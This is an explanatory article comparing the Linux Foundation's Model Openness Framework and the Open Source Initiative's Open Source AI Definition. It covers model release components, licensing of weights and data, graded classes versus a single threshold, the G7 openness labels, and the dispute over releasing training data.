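# The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework and the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition

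## What an AI model release contains and who defines openness

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) and the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), both from 2024, are standards for judging how open an artificial intelligence model is. The MOF comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit consortium of technology companies, and sorts model releases into three classes. The OSAID comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the established definition of open source software, and sets a single threshold for calling a model "open source AI".

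Many developers describe the models they put online for anyone to download as open, but what they release varies widely. One developer may publish a single file of numbers under a licence that forbids certain uses, while another may publish the numbers, all of the code and all of the training text without restrictions. Comparing the two releases requires some knowledge of what a model consists of and how a licence affects each part.

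### The parts of a model release

Suppose a university group builds a small language model to answer questions about gardening. The group collects web pages, old manuals and forum posts as training data. Its data-processing code removes menus and duplicate pages and cuts the text into tokens, the short pieces of words that a language model operates on. At this point the model is only a design, which the group has written as architecture code specifying how many layers of calculation the model has and how they connect.

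The training code runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. After a great many adjustments, the group has a finished file of weights, plus copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Inference code then loads the weights into the architecture and runs the model to answer a user's question.

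The group then writes a few hundred questions to test the quality of the model's answers, along with a script to mark them, and records the scores in a table. It also writes a research paper explaining how it made the model, a model card of a page or two describing the model's intended uses, performance and risks, and a data card summarising the contents and origin of the training data.

The group can publish any selection of these parts. An outsider who has the architecture, weights and inference code can run and adapt the model. But if the model recommends a banned pesticide, the outsider needs the training data to search the manuals for the source of that advice. To rebuild the model without the manual that contains it, the outsider also needs the processing and training code and enough computing power to repeat the training.

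In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) divide a model release into 17 components. They found that most developers publish only the architecture and the final weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence or what else the developer releases. White and colleagues use "completeness" for how many components a developer releases and "openness" for the licences on those components, because a developer who calls a model "open" could mean either.

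### What an open source licence permits

Copyright lets a program's author control who may copy or change it, so putting code online does not alone give anyone the right to reuse it. An open source licence gives everyone that right in advance. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Open Source Initiative sets out ten criteria for such licences. The Open Source Definition (OSD) requires a licence to allow modified versions and to let people give away or sell the software without paying a royalty. A licence may not exclude any person, group or field of use (the OSD's examples of fields are business and genetic research). The same rights must apply to everyone who later receives a copy, without any further agreement to sign.

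Open source licences can still impose conditions. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require users to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. The OSI reviews licences against the OSD, and those that pass are called OSI-approved licences.

Many AI models and datasets are shared without a licence. White and colleagues cite a count of the Hugging Face Hub, a large site for sharing models, in which 64.67% of models and 72.13% of datasets had none. Where copyright applies, people can download this material but have no permission to reuse it.

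An ordinary open source licence works for a model's code but only partly for the rest of the release. Open source licences are essentially copyright licences, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, and courts accept that copyright can cover source code. Weights are less likely to qualify because copyright requires a human author and an automated procedure produces the weights, though no settled precedent exists. If weights have no copyright, users need no copyright permission to copy them, and the developer cannot use copyright to enforce conditions such as keeping a notice. Other rights may still apply, such as database and trade secret rights, which TechTarget's *A legal minefield* says Apache 2.0 does not cover.

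White and colleagues also note that most permissive licences do not mention data or address the right to modify and redistribute weights. They warn that a developer could exploit this gap by demanding royalties once a model had become widely used, but they cite no case of this and call the question an untested legal grey area. They class weights as data and prefer an open-data licence for them, but their list of acceptable licences for weights also includes OSI-approved software licences. By their account, using a software licence for weights leaves users with some legal uncertainty but does not disqualify a release.

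| Part of the release | Kind of material | Licences that White and colleagues accept |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, data-processing, training, inference and evaluation code | Code | Any OSI-approved licence |
| Weights | Data | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a Linux Foundation licence for data; also OSI-approved and permissive open-data licences |
| Training data | Data | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0 or CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution; also any other licence, or none |
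| Evaluation data | Data | Preferably CDLA-Permissive-2.0; also CC-BY-4.0 and other permissive open-data licences |
| Evaluation results, papers, model card and data card | Documentation | Preferably CC-BY-4.0; also other permissive content licences |

The gardening group did not write the manuals or forum posts in its training data, and it can license only what it owns. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, owners of the underlying data may still bring claims even where the weights carry a permissive licence. Dataset publishers mostly use Creative Commons licences, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that many of these forbid commercial use or altered versions, restrictions that the OSD does not allow.

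*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement among lawyers and developers on whether standard open source licences can govern weights, or under what conditions. The OSI has avoided taking a side. Its OSAID asks for OSI-approved "licenses" for code but only for OSI-approved "terms" for weights, because, as the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains, nobody yet knows which legal instrument will secure the freedom to use weights.

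### The preferred form for modification

A licence to change a program is of little use to someone who has only the compiled version, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Point 2 of the OSD therefore requires the source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately scrambled code and the half-processed output of another program do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative justifies the rule by saying that it wants software to be easy to improve, so software must be easy to modify.

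It is not obvious how the rule applies to the gardening model, because its weights resemble a compiled program but developers often modify them directly. As with a compiled program, an automatic process generates the weights and nobody can read them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes this comparison, likening source code to a complete blueprint and open weights to the finished artefact. Programmers seldom modify compiled software directly, but in fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on a small amount of new data, such as a few thousand questions about tropical plants, without using the original collection. For other changes, such as removing the pesticide manual from the model's training altogether, the weights are a poor starting point and the developer needs the original data.

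Training a model is also harder to repeat than compiling a program. The Open Source Initiative contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from the source, but even a model's own creators have trouble repeating a training run and getting the same result. The OSD never required the release of compilers, because they follow common standards and are generally interchangeable. Training code has no such standard, so an outsider who lacks the developer's version may be unable to repeat the training.

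When the OSI took up the subject in 2022, its main question was what point 2 meant for AI, and by its own account "nobody had a clear answer". The hardest part was whether the preferred form includes the training data, which became the most contested issue in drafting the OSAID.

### The two organisations

The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, is a California public benefit corporation with charitable tax status. It works mainly as a standards body, maintaining the Open Source Definition (OSD) and running the licence approval programme. The OSD was originally adapted from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux. The organisation judges legal texts but does not certify individual software projects, and it follows the same practice for AI.

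The Linux Foundation is also a non-profit, but it falls under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *How Does the Linux Foundation Work and What Does it Do?*, traces it to a laboratory that IBM, HP, Intel and other companies founded in 2000 to support Linux. The laboratory merged with another group in 2007 to form the present organisation. By June 2024 the foundation had more than 1,800 company members and supported about 1,000 projects. Most of the key maintainers of its largest projects are full-time employees of member companies.

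The Linux Foundation runs its AI work through a subsidiary body, the LF AI & Data Foundation, whose leading members include Amazon's cloud division, Intel and IBM. A group within it, the Generative AI Commons, maintains the Model Openness Framework (MOF). The MOF paper came from people at the Linux Foundation, the Generative AI Commons, IBM, the University of Oxford and Columbia University.

The Open Source Initiative lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux Foundation among the employers of the people who helped draft the OSAID. Although these people took part in a personal capacity, their involvement makes it too simple to call the Model Openness Framework the industry's standard and the OSAID the community's.

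### From 2022 to October 2024

Both organisations were reacting to open-washing, the practice of calling a model open or open source when its licence or the parts released do not justify the claim. White and colleagues attribute this partly to many developers not realising that open source licences were meant for conventional software.

The OSI started first, in 2022, with six podcasts and four online panels called Deep Dive: AI. One of the panellists was Ibrahim Haddad, later a co-author of the MOF paper and head of LF AI & Data. The OSI concluded that traditional software licensing could not cover AI systems. By its own account, it proposed a drafting process in early 2023 that would end in 2025. Its partners thought this far too slow, fearing that "open source AI" would lose all definite meaning in the meantime or that European Union regulators would define it without them. The OSI's board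 set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition point to existing systems that satisfied it.

The Linux Foundation's work became public in September 2023, when the LF AI & Data Foundation (2023) launched the Generative AI Commons. The announcement described a planned framework, which became the MOF, for assessing generative AI projects by the availability of their components and their use of OSI-approved licences.

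In autumn 2023, the OSI held workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa to adapt the four freedoms of the free software movement (to use, study, modify and share) to AI. That December, the AI.Dev conference hosted a session on defining open source AI, which Hermoni and Edelsohn later described on the LF AI & Data blog.

The two projects had their closest contact in February 2024, when the OSI set up working groups to determine which parts of a system people need in order to exercise the four freedoms. The groups examined three language models (BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia) and OpenCV, a library of image-analysis software. They took their list of components from a pre-release version of the MOF and voted on whether each one was necessary for each freedom. Cailean Osborne, second author on the MOF paper, was in the Pythia group.

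The OSI turned votes into recommendations by comparing each component's total with the average total for all components. Components with more than twice the average were rated "required", and those with between 1.5 times and twice the average were rated "likely required". Training code, inference code, architecture, weights and supporting software libraries were rated required, and data-processing code likely required. The four groups together had only 32 listed members, and the OSI has since said that it meant the vote as a signal of priorities for public comment.

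The results went into draft 0.0.6 of the OSAID on 10 March 2024, and the MOF paper appeared on 21 March. Four days later, in a weekly update titled *Open Source AI Definition* (2024), the Open Source Initiative said that the groups had used the paper's list and that it would cite the paper's component definitions from then on. A note in draft 0.0.7.1 of *The Open Source AI Definition* describes the accompanying checklist as based on the paper. The final text still shares wording with the paper by White and colleagues, as both refer to checkpoints from "key intermediate stages of training" and to the "final optimizer state", which lets someone resume training where the developer stopped.

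The two bodies meant the vocabulary for different uses. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, said that the MOF "allows people to grade models", according to an August 2024 article on the website of CNCF, the foundation's cloud computing arm. Before the OSAID was finished, Haddad of the LF AI & Data Foundation wrote in a post that that foundation's work on models was much narrower than the OSI's effort to define open source AI as a whole.

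The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh. The definition requires a developer to provide the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data.

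## Graded classes and a single threshold

The MOF and the OSAID have nearly the same licence requirements, and a model whose weights carry a ban on commercial use fails both. They treat incomplete releases differently. The MOF places them in one of three classes if they are openly licensed. The OSAID lists what a developer must provide, and a release that lacks any item does not qualify as open source AI.

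### How the MOF assigns a class

The MOF judges each component's openness separately. Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, calls openness a "binary property": a component is open if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and share it, and not open otherwise. A model's class then depends on which of the 17 components the developer has released on those terms.

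Each class includes everything in the class below it. The lowest, Class III (Open Model), requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. According to LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), these are enough to fine-tune the model or build a product on it. Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, the evaluation data and supporting software libraries, so outsiders can check the developer's benchmark scores. Class I (Open Science) adds the training datasets, the data-processing code, a full research paper and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. With these, outsiders can audit the model from end to end or try to build a similar one.

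A component under a restrictive licence counts as unreleased. Suppose the university group with the gardening model publishes every part but forbids commercial use of its training code. Class II requires openly licensed training code, so the model drops to Class III. If the group puts the same restriction on the weights, the model gets no class, however much else the group publishes. The main exception is the training datasets, which the MOF accepts under any licence.

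White and colleagues therefore warn readers not to mistake the classes for a gradient of openness. They contrast the MOF with an earlier scheme by Irene Solaiman, which places releases along a gradient and treats both GPT-J and BLOOM as open. The MOF considers GPT-J, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, open because it is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. It considers BLOOM, from the large research collaboration BigScience, only "source-available" because its OpenRAIL licence restricts what people may do with the model.

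The best case for the MOF is practical. White and colleagues preferred classes to a calculated index because a class gives developers a definite list of what to release next. A developer could raise a point score by writing better documentation, without changing what anyone could do with the model. Classes also correspond to particular tasks, so a company that only wants to fine-tune a model needs only Class III, while a researcher tracing the source of a bias needs Class I. Because the licence rule comes first, a developer cannot make up for a restrictive licence by publishing more papers.

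Osborne, a co-author of the Model Openness Framework, acknowledges that developers find it complicated to apply, since they must choose a suitable licence for each component and keep track of licence files in several places. He adds that most users do not understand what the licences imply and may not notice when one component's licence changes. White and colleagues also concede that the framework does not fully apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that a model's class does not indicate how safe it is or how well it performs.

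### What the OSAID requires

The OSAID starts from the recipient's four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without modifications. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the preferred form for modification, which for machine learning consists of data information, code and parameters.

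Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any the developer cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that outsiders can get, free or for a fee, and say where to find it.

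The code requirement covers the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. Parameters are the weights and any other configuration settings. Intermediate training checkpoints appear in the definition only as an example of what a developer might include.

The OSAID's requirements are the same whatever the developer calls the release. A company that publishes only a file of weights cannot describe them as "open source weights", because the OSAID also requires the data information and code used to produce them.

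The argument for a single threshold is that outsiders need the required elements together. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants them to be able to fork an AI system, meaning to develop it separately, using the same information as the original developers, and weights alone do not allow that. A single threshold also gives "open source AI" one meaning, so users who see the label on a model know what must come with it. Others can still ask for more. The OSI points to the Digital Public Goods Standard, which already adds its own requirements to the Open Source Definition for software.

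### The OSI's bar and the MOF's classes

The components that the OSAID requires do not match up neatly with a single cutoff between the MOF's Class III and Class I. In its checklist for the OSAID, which borrows the MOF's components, the Open Source Initiative suggests thinking of the OSAID's requirements as "a bar" laid over the range of MOF classes. On that view, every model above the bar would qualify as open source AI.

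| Component | Where the MOF first requires it | OSAID checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Class III | Required |
| Final weights | Class III | Required |
| Technical report | Class III, unless a research paper replaces it | Part of the data requirement |
| Data card | Class III | Part of the data requirement |
| Evaluation results | Class III | Optional |
| Model card | Class III | Optional |
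| Sample outputs | Optional | Optional |
| Training, validation and testing code | Class II | Required |
| Inference code | Class II | Required |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Class II, partly optional | Required |
| Evaluation code | Class II | Optional |
| Evaluation data | Class II | Optional |
| Data-processing code | Class I | Required |
| Training datasets | Class I | Part of the data requirement |
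| Research paper | Class I | Part of the data requirement |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Class I | Not listed separately |
| Model metadata | Optional | Optional |

The clearest mismatch is data-processing code, which the OSAID requires but the MOF requires only in Class I. A model can therefore meet every condition of Class II and still fail the OSAID. The MOF also requires evaluation results and model cards, which the OSAID does not. A developer could publish all the code, the weights and the training data, call the result open source AI, and still fail to reach even Class III because it lacks a model card.

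A Class I release should normally meet the OSI's definition, since it contains everything on the required list except supporting libraries, which *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026) still marks as optional. Arnaud Le Hors works at IBM and co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, which maintains the MOF.

The two lists differ because they serve different purposes. Test scores and a model card help a bank or a school decide whether a model suits its needs, but they don't help much with rebuilding it. Most users will never open the data-processing code, but nobody can recreate the training data properly without it.

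The checklist is also vague about data. If the developer releases the datasets, the requirement "should be satisfied". If not, a reviewer has to work out whether the paper, the technical report and the data card together contain everything the definition requires. The OSI lists this vagueness and the checklist's close ties to generative AI among its known problems, and describes the checklist as a learning tool, not a manual for evaluating systems.

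### Three releases under both standards

If a developer publishes a model's architecture and weights under Apache 2.0, along with a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card, but nothing else, the release qualifies for Class III. It fails the OSAID because the developer did not release the training and data-processing code, which documentation cannot replace.

Many well-known models resemble this one. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, cites OpenAI's gpt-oss family as a prominent example of releasing weights under Apache 2.0 while disclosing little else. By that description, gpt-oss fails the OSAID. It may not qualify for Class III either, because the MOF requires information about the data as well as an open licence.

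In the second case, a hospital trains a model on patients' records and tests it on other records from the same wards. The law forbids it to share any of these records. The OSI had medical AI in mind when it wrote the OSAID, and the hospital can meet the definition by publishing its weights, all of its code and a description of the records. The description must be precise enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

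Under the MOF, the same release does much worse. It can't qualify for Class I without the training datasets. Class II requires the evaluation data, except for standard tests already in wide circulation, so the hospital's private test records rule out that class too. Even Class III is doubtful, because the LF AI & Data specification requires developers who have built a custom benchmark to include it in full with their evaluation results. If a set of patient records counts as a custom benchmark, the hospital's model doesn't qualify for any class.

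The specification does not define "custom benchmark", and a lenient reader might accept the hospital's scores without the records behind them. The hospital could also remove this obstacle to Class II by testing its model only on a public medical benchmark, but doctors elsewhere would then know less about how the model performs on real patients. In this case the MOF is more demanding than the OSAID, mainly because of its rules on testing, although the OSAID is often the stricter standard.

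OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is easy to classify under both standards. AI2's *Open Language Model* lists a training dataset of three trillion tokens and the code that produced it, the weights, the training and inference code, the evaluation suite and more than 500 checkpoints for each model. Together with an openly licensed paper and the usual cards, these components cover Class I, and the OSI's reviewers found that OLMo also met the OSAID. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records that AI2 also published and documented the training data for Olmo 3.1, a December 2025 version under Apache 2.0.

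### Who applies the standards

Before settling the definition, the OSI asked volunteers to test it on existing models. Five passed: OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the research project LLM360. The OSI thought three others, BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon, would probably pass if their developers changed the licences or other legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

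The OSI said all four models failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. Mixtral must have failed because of its components, since Osborne lists it among the models under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence. The OSI's volunteers, like White and colleagues, found that BLOOM had the right components but the wrong licence.

*Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a post on the OSI's discussion forum, attributes the volunteers' difficulties more to the work of locating the components of a system someone else had built than to unclear wording in the definition. The post suggests that the Linux Foundation's online tool for the MOF could help, with OSAID compliance added as an extra layer.

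The OSI does not issue certifications, so none of the results is one. A developer that calls a model open source AI under the OSAID is making its own claim, which others can check against the definition's text.

Developers assess their own models under the MOF, which also has no central authority to classify them. They usually use the Model Openness Tool, a website where they enter each component and its licence. According to LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool* guide, the tool checks for a licence on the component itself, then for one covering all components of that type, then for one covering the whole release. If it finds an open licence meant for another kind of material, such as a software licence on weights, it accepts the component with a warning. It then gives the model a class and a badge that the developer can display.

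Anyone can propose a new entry or a correction, and people other than the developer take part. For example, Le Hors, posting as lehors in *Add MOT badge to README.md file*, proposed putting a Class I badge on Amber's download page. White and colleagues rely on developers to be honest and on the public to report mistakes. They expect a false claim to damage the reputation of whoever makes it.

One of the tool's best-known entries shows how much this leaves to judgement. The LF AI & Data Foundation announced that Aquila-VL-2B, a model for images and text from the Chinese research institute BAAI, was the first to reach Class I. BAAI built it around an existing language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The announcement links to the data BAAI used to train the combined model, but not to Qwen's training data. The MOF's definition of training data includes data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage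 of training, so the Class I rating seems to depend on treating Qwen's own training as outside the release.

### Whether AI needs grades

Critics of a single threshold argue that it suits software better than AI. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* points out that many components together influence how an AI model works, so it is hard to say what modifying its "source code" would mean.

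People also want different things from a model. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who designed the European Open Source AI Index, describe users who want the best models for education, or a quick list of every model with both source code and scientific documentation. A yes-or-no verdict is little help to them. Mixtral and Llama 2 both failed the OSI's validation, but a company can build on Mixtral under a standard open source licence, while Llama 2 comes with Meta's own restrictions. Models that pass can also differ, since OLMo comes with its training data and the hospital's model would come with none.

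Supporters of a single threshold worry that grades make the word "open" less clear. OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for openness in technology, insists in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that "Open Source is not a gradient, it is a binary". It argues that people either have the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system or they do not, and that degrees of openness would blur that test. A developer that shares little could then describe its model as partly open and let customers assume it is open.

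This objection only partly applies to the MOF. A model with restrictive terms on its weights gets no class, so its developer cannot use the framework to present it as somewhat open. But the lowest class is named "Open Model", and a developer can earn that label without releasing any training code or training data. Someone who saw the label without knowing the three classes could easily think the model was open source in the OSI's sense.

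Much of the disagreement is therefore about names. The MOF also has a threshold, at the bottom of Class III, which is lower than the OSAID's for code and higher for documentation. Grades provide detail that anyone choosing a model can use, and the OSAID doesn't prevent people from publishing that detail. The case for a strict line is strongest for the term "open source", because the OSI has maintained a fixed definition of it for software since 1998 and people rely on that definition without reading each licence.

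Governments have since tried to combine the two approaches. On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a non-binding text in Paris, *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*. It declares that openness in AI "is not binary" and asks anyone who describes a model as open to state which components are available and with what restrictions. The ministers then set out four labels, from most to least open:

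- Open Source AI with Open Data has its weights, deployment code, training code and full training data under an open source licence.
- Open Source AI has the same parts, except that a developer may substitute data information where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible.
- Open Weights AI has only its weights and deployment code under an open source licence.
- Weights Available AI has its weights and deployment code under a licence that restricts their use, for example to certain countries or to non-commercial purposes.

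The text places models on a spectrum but sets firm boundaries between the terms. A model with a restrictive licence is still on the spectrum but cannot be called "open". The text also defines "Open Weights" more narrowly than in everyday use, where people often apply the term to any model they can download.

The OSI spent three months helping to draft the text. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), the criteria for Open Source AI broadly follow the OSAID but are stricter about when developers may withhold training data. The labels do not match the MOF's classes any better than the OSAID does. The Open Weights AI label requires code to run the model, which the MOF leaves to Class II, but not the test results or model card that the MOF requires even in Class III, its lowest class.

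By the G7's criteria, OLMo is Open Source AI with Open Data, and the hospital's model is Open Source AI. The weights released with documentation alone are Open Weights AI, provided that the developer adds the deployment code. BLOOM's licence puts it in the lowest group, below a model with no published training code or data, even though the OSI judged that only BLOOM's legal terms kept it from qualifying as open source.

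## Whether the training data must be released

The OSAID lets a developer describe its training data instead of releasing it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends this rule with claims about what training data is, how people modify models and what the law allows. Critics reply that nobody can fully study, reproduce or repair a model without the data.

### The OSI's argument

The argument starts from a difference between data and source code. In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative rejects the idea that "training data is how the model gets programmed". Programmers set out what a program does in its source code, whereas a model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways its developers can't predict or explain.

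The OSI also holds that people can modify a trained model without its original data. Practitioners do not necessarily use that data, and fine-tuning does not require it. For deeper changes, the OSI expects people to retrain. Someone with the code and the data information could train a new model on public data alone.

The OSI's strongest argument is that developers may lawfully train on much material that they may not redistribute. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), European Union copyright law allows AI training on copyrighted works but gives no right to redistribute them. Patients may agree to have their records used in medical AI but not published. Copyright law also differs between countries, and a large dataset will almost inevitably contain some protected material by accident.

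The Open Source Initiative's post *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was being drafted, gave the example of the Pile, the dataset used to train EleutherAI's Pythia models. The Pile went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. The OSI asked whether, if the definition required releasing the dataset, such a model would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open source when the dataset disappeared. The OSI also pointed to federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its various holders and never produces a dataset to release.

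A participant in the forum discussion of *Explaining the concept of Data information* described a simpler case. The owner of a public web page reserves all rights but does not opt out of AI training. A developer may train on the page but would break the law by republishing it in a dataset.

The OSI concludes that requiring the release of all training data would limit open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained on open data, while proprietary developers kept using all other data. In BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, similarly warned that insisting on a standard no model builder would meet "could end up backfiring".

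The legal argument justifies an exception only for developers who cannot release their data. The claim about modification is also hard to reconcile with another answer in the same FAQ, where the OSI includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form for modifying an AI system.

### Four classes of data

The FAQ divides training data into four classes by legal status and gives developers a different duty for each.

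| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do, according to the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that people can copy, keep, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it remains available | Disclose it, with full details of where to obtain it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, including for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to obtain it |
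| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | Describe it in enough detail for others to build a dataset with the same structure from their own data |

The data clause in the final text of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a description of the data and lists of sources, but does not require the developer to publish a dataset. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) interprets the clause the same way.

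The difference between the definition and the FAQ is small for text from public websites, since a developer can satisfy both by listing where to find it. The difference matters more for data that a developer owns. Suppose the members of the gardening group write 5,000 questions and answers to fine-tune their model. The definition requires them only to describe this material, but the FAQ appears to require them to share it, since nothing prevents them from doing so.

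The OSI's later statements do not settle the matter. Its 2025 report summarised the rule as complete training data, or detailed information "when distribution isn't possible", which is close to the FAQ. But when the G7 ministers limited the exception to cases where sharing is legally or technically impossible, the OSI described this as more restrictive than its own definition, which implies that the OSAID lets developers withhold data in other cases too. Since the OSAID's text sets the requirements, the FAQ is better evidence of what the OSI would like developers to do than of what they must do.

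### The case for requiring the data

Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, rejects the OSI's starting point. He told BigDATAwire that if the data is at least a significant part of a model's source code, "we have an open source AI whose source is not open". He expected businesses to find the definition too weak to rely on and to add their own conditions about data.

Sam Johnston was one of the most persistent critics during the drafting. His 2024 post on the OSI's forum, *The Missing Third Leg*, discussed Whisper, the OpenAI speech-recognition model he had used to transcribe 18 of the OSI's public meetings. He could use and share Whisper because OpenAI had released its code and weights under the MIT licence, but he argued that without the training data he could hardly study it or modify it beyond limited fine-tuning. Whisper is an imperfect example because, by Johnston's own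 account, OpenAI had also withheld the code that prepared the data. The OSAID requires that code, so Whisper would fail the definition as well.

A researcher replying to Johnston explained why similar data can't replace the original data in science. If a team changes Whisper's training code, trains on different data and gets better results, it can't tell whether the new code or the new data caused the improvement. The OSI answers that a skilled person can use the data information to build a substantially equivalent system. That may be enough for a company that wants a working product, but researchers need the same data to run a controlled experiment.

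Others doubted that outsiders could check a developer's description of its data. In the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition*, one participant argued that for some models the only way to confirm which data produced the weights is to repeat the training. The OSI replies in its FAQ that the Open Source Definition has never required reproducibility for software either, and that data information makes reproducibility possible without making it compulsory. The participant answered that people can inspect a compiled program and compare it with its source code, but cannot do the same with a model's weights.

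Releasing the data would not completely solve this problem. Another participant in the thread pointed out that large training runs contain random variation and hardware errors, so a second run would not give identical weights. The critic thought developers could record these sources of randomness, though doing so would have drawbacks.

*OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports a public session at which the OSI's vice chair, Thierry Carrez, also defended the OSI's position on grounds of cost. He said that rebuilding models is not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it. A reader of the article objected that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware. Carrez's point also weakens the case for data information, whose stated purpose is to let a skilled person build an equivalent system, because doing so takes about as much computing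 power with substitute data as with the original.

Several participants also found the wording too vague to enforce. One asked what counts as "equivalent" and how much leeway "substantially" gives, and warned that developers could use synthetic data to hide their real sources. The final definition lists in detail what the description must cover, but it keeps both words.

Critics answered the claim that nobody could meet a stricter rule by citing OLMo and StarCoder2, whose training datasets are available. The OSI replies that such datasets are legally fragile, and it thinks Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, has the same uncertainties as the Pile. Johnston accepted the implication, writing that a model should immediately stop qualifying as open source if its data became unavailable, just as a Linux distribution would if its source code went offline. This is consistent, but a model could then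 lose its open source status after a company had built a product on it, through no fault of the company.

Some critics proposed that developers who cannot share their data should release synthetic data instead. The OSI rejected this as expensive and untested at scale.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, have broader objections. Brock told FOSS Force in 2025 that the existing definition worked and that adding another had started to undermine it. She would define openness separately for software, data, models and weights. Members of the OSI's board argued in 2024 that they needed a definition because companies were already misusing the term.

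Perens noted that most AI companies had not accepted the OSI's authority and that open-washing continued. He also saw a problem with AI systems that remember conversations, because their users become contributors and many would not want their contributions made public. This problem applies more to services that store what users tell them than to a downloaded model whose weights stay fixed.

### The working-group vote

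The OSI supports its claim about modification partly with the February 2024 vote, in which its working groups assessed the components of four AI systems. Training datasets received a rating of "maybe required", the level below "required" and "likely required". Testing datasets, usage documentation and research papers received the same rating, which apparently applies to components with between 1 and 1.5 times the average number of votes.

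The first draft based on the vote included only the two higher categories. The Open Source Initiative later acknowledged that it had drawn the line below "likely required" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that did not require training datasets would let in systems that were clearly not open source, such as Llama. In the next phase, volunteers checked whether such a definition would admit Pythia, despite the legal challenge to its dataset, and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama.

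The draft sorted those models as the OSI had hoped. In its FAQ, the OSI treats this as confirmation that code matters more than data for modifying a system. But the volunteers only checked what developers had published. None of them had to modify a model without its data, and most could not finish their reviews because they could not find the necessary documents.

Critics also disputed the count. Only the Llama 2 group, which included two Meta employees among its eight members, could vote minus one on a component. The OSI calls this an oversight and says the results were the same when it recounted without the negative votes. Johnston claims that without them, the vote favoured requiring training data. The OSI recorded the votes in a public spreadsheet, so others can repeat the calculation, although the answer may depend on which category they count as a requirement.

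Johnston believes that the OSI had made up its mind before the vote. He points out that someone at the first public meeting, in January 2024, had already suggested that a detailed description of the data might be enough. This shows that the idea came before the vote, but not that the OSI had settled on it, and Carrez has said that the board had no strong position at the start. Johnston also quotes the OSI admitting that it never meant the results to be "scientific, nor representative, nor democratic". By that description, the vote is weak evidence of how practitioners modify models.

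### The Linux Foundation's position

The MOF requires the release of training datasets only in Class I, its highest class, and accepts them under any licence or none. Class I is therefore stricter than the OSAID about releasing data but looser about licences, because the OSAID requires OSI-approved terms even for the description of the data.

The MOF paper, in a passage quoted in the draft 0.0.9 thread, explains the choice on the grounds that most pre-training data is under copyright, so a model's developer cannot license it to others. The paper still expects Class I datasets to be available without a paywall or a personal request. Johnston favoured much the same compromise for the OSAID, with access to the data but no requirement for open licences.

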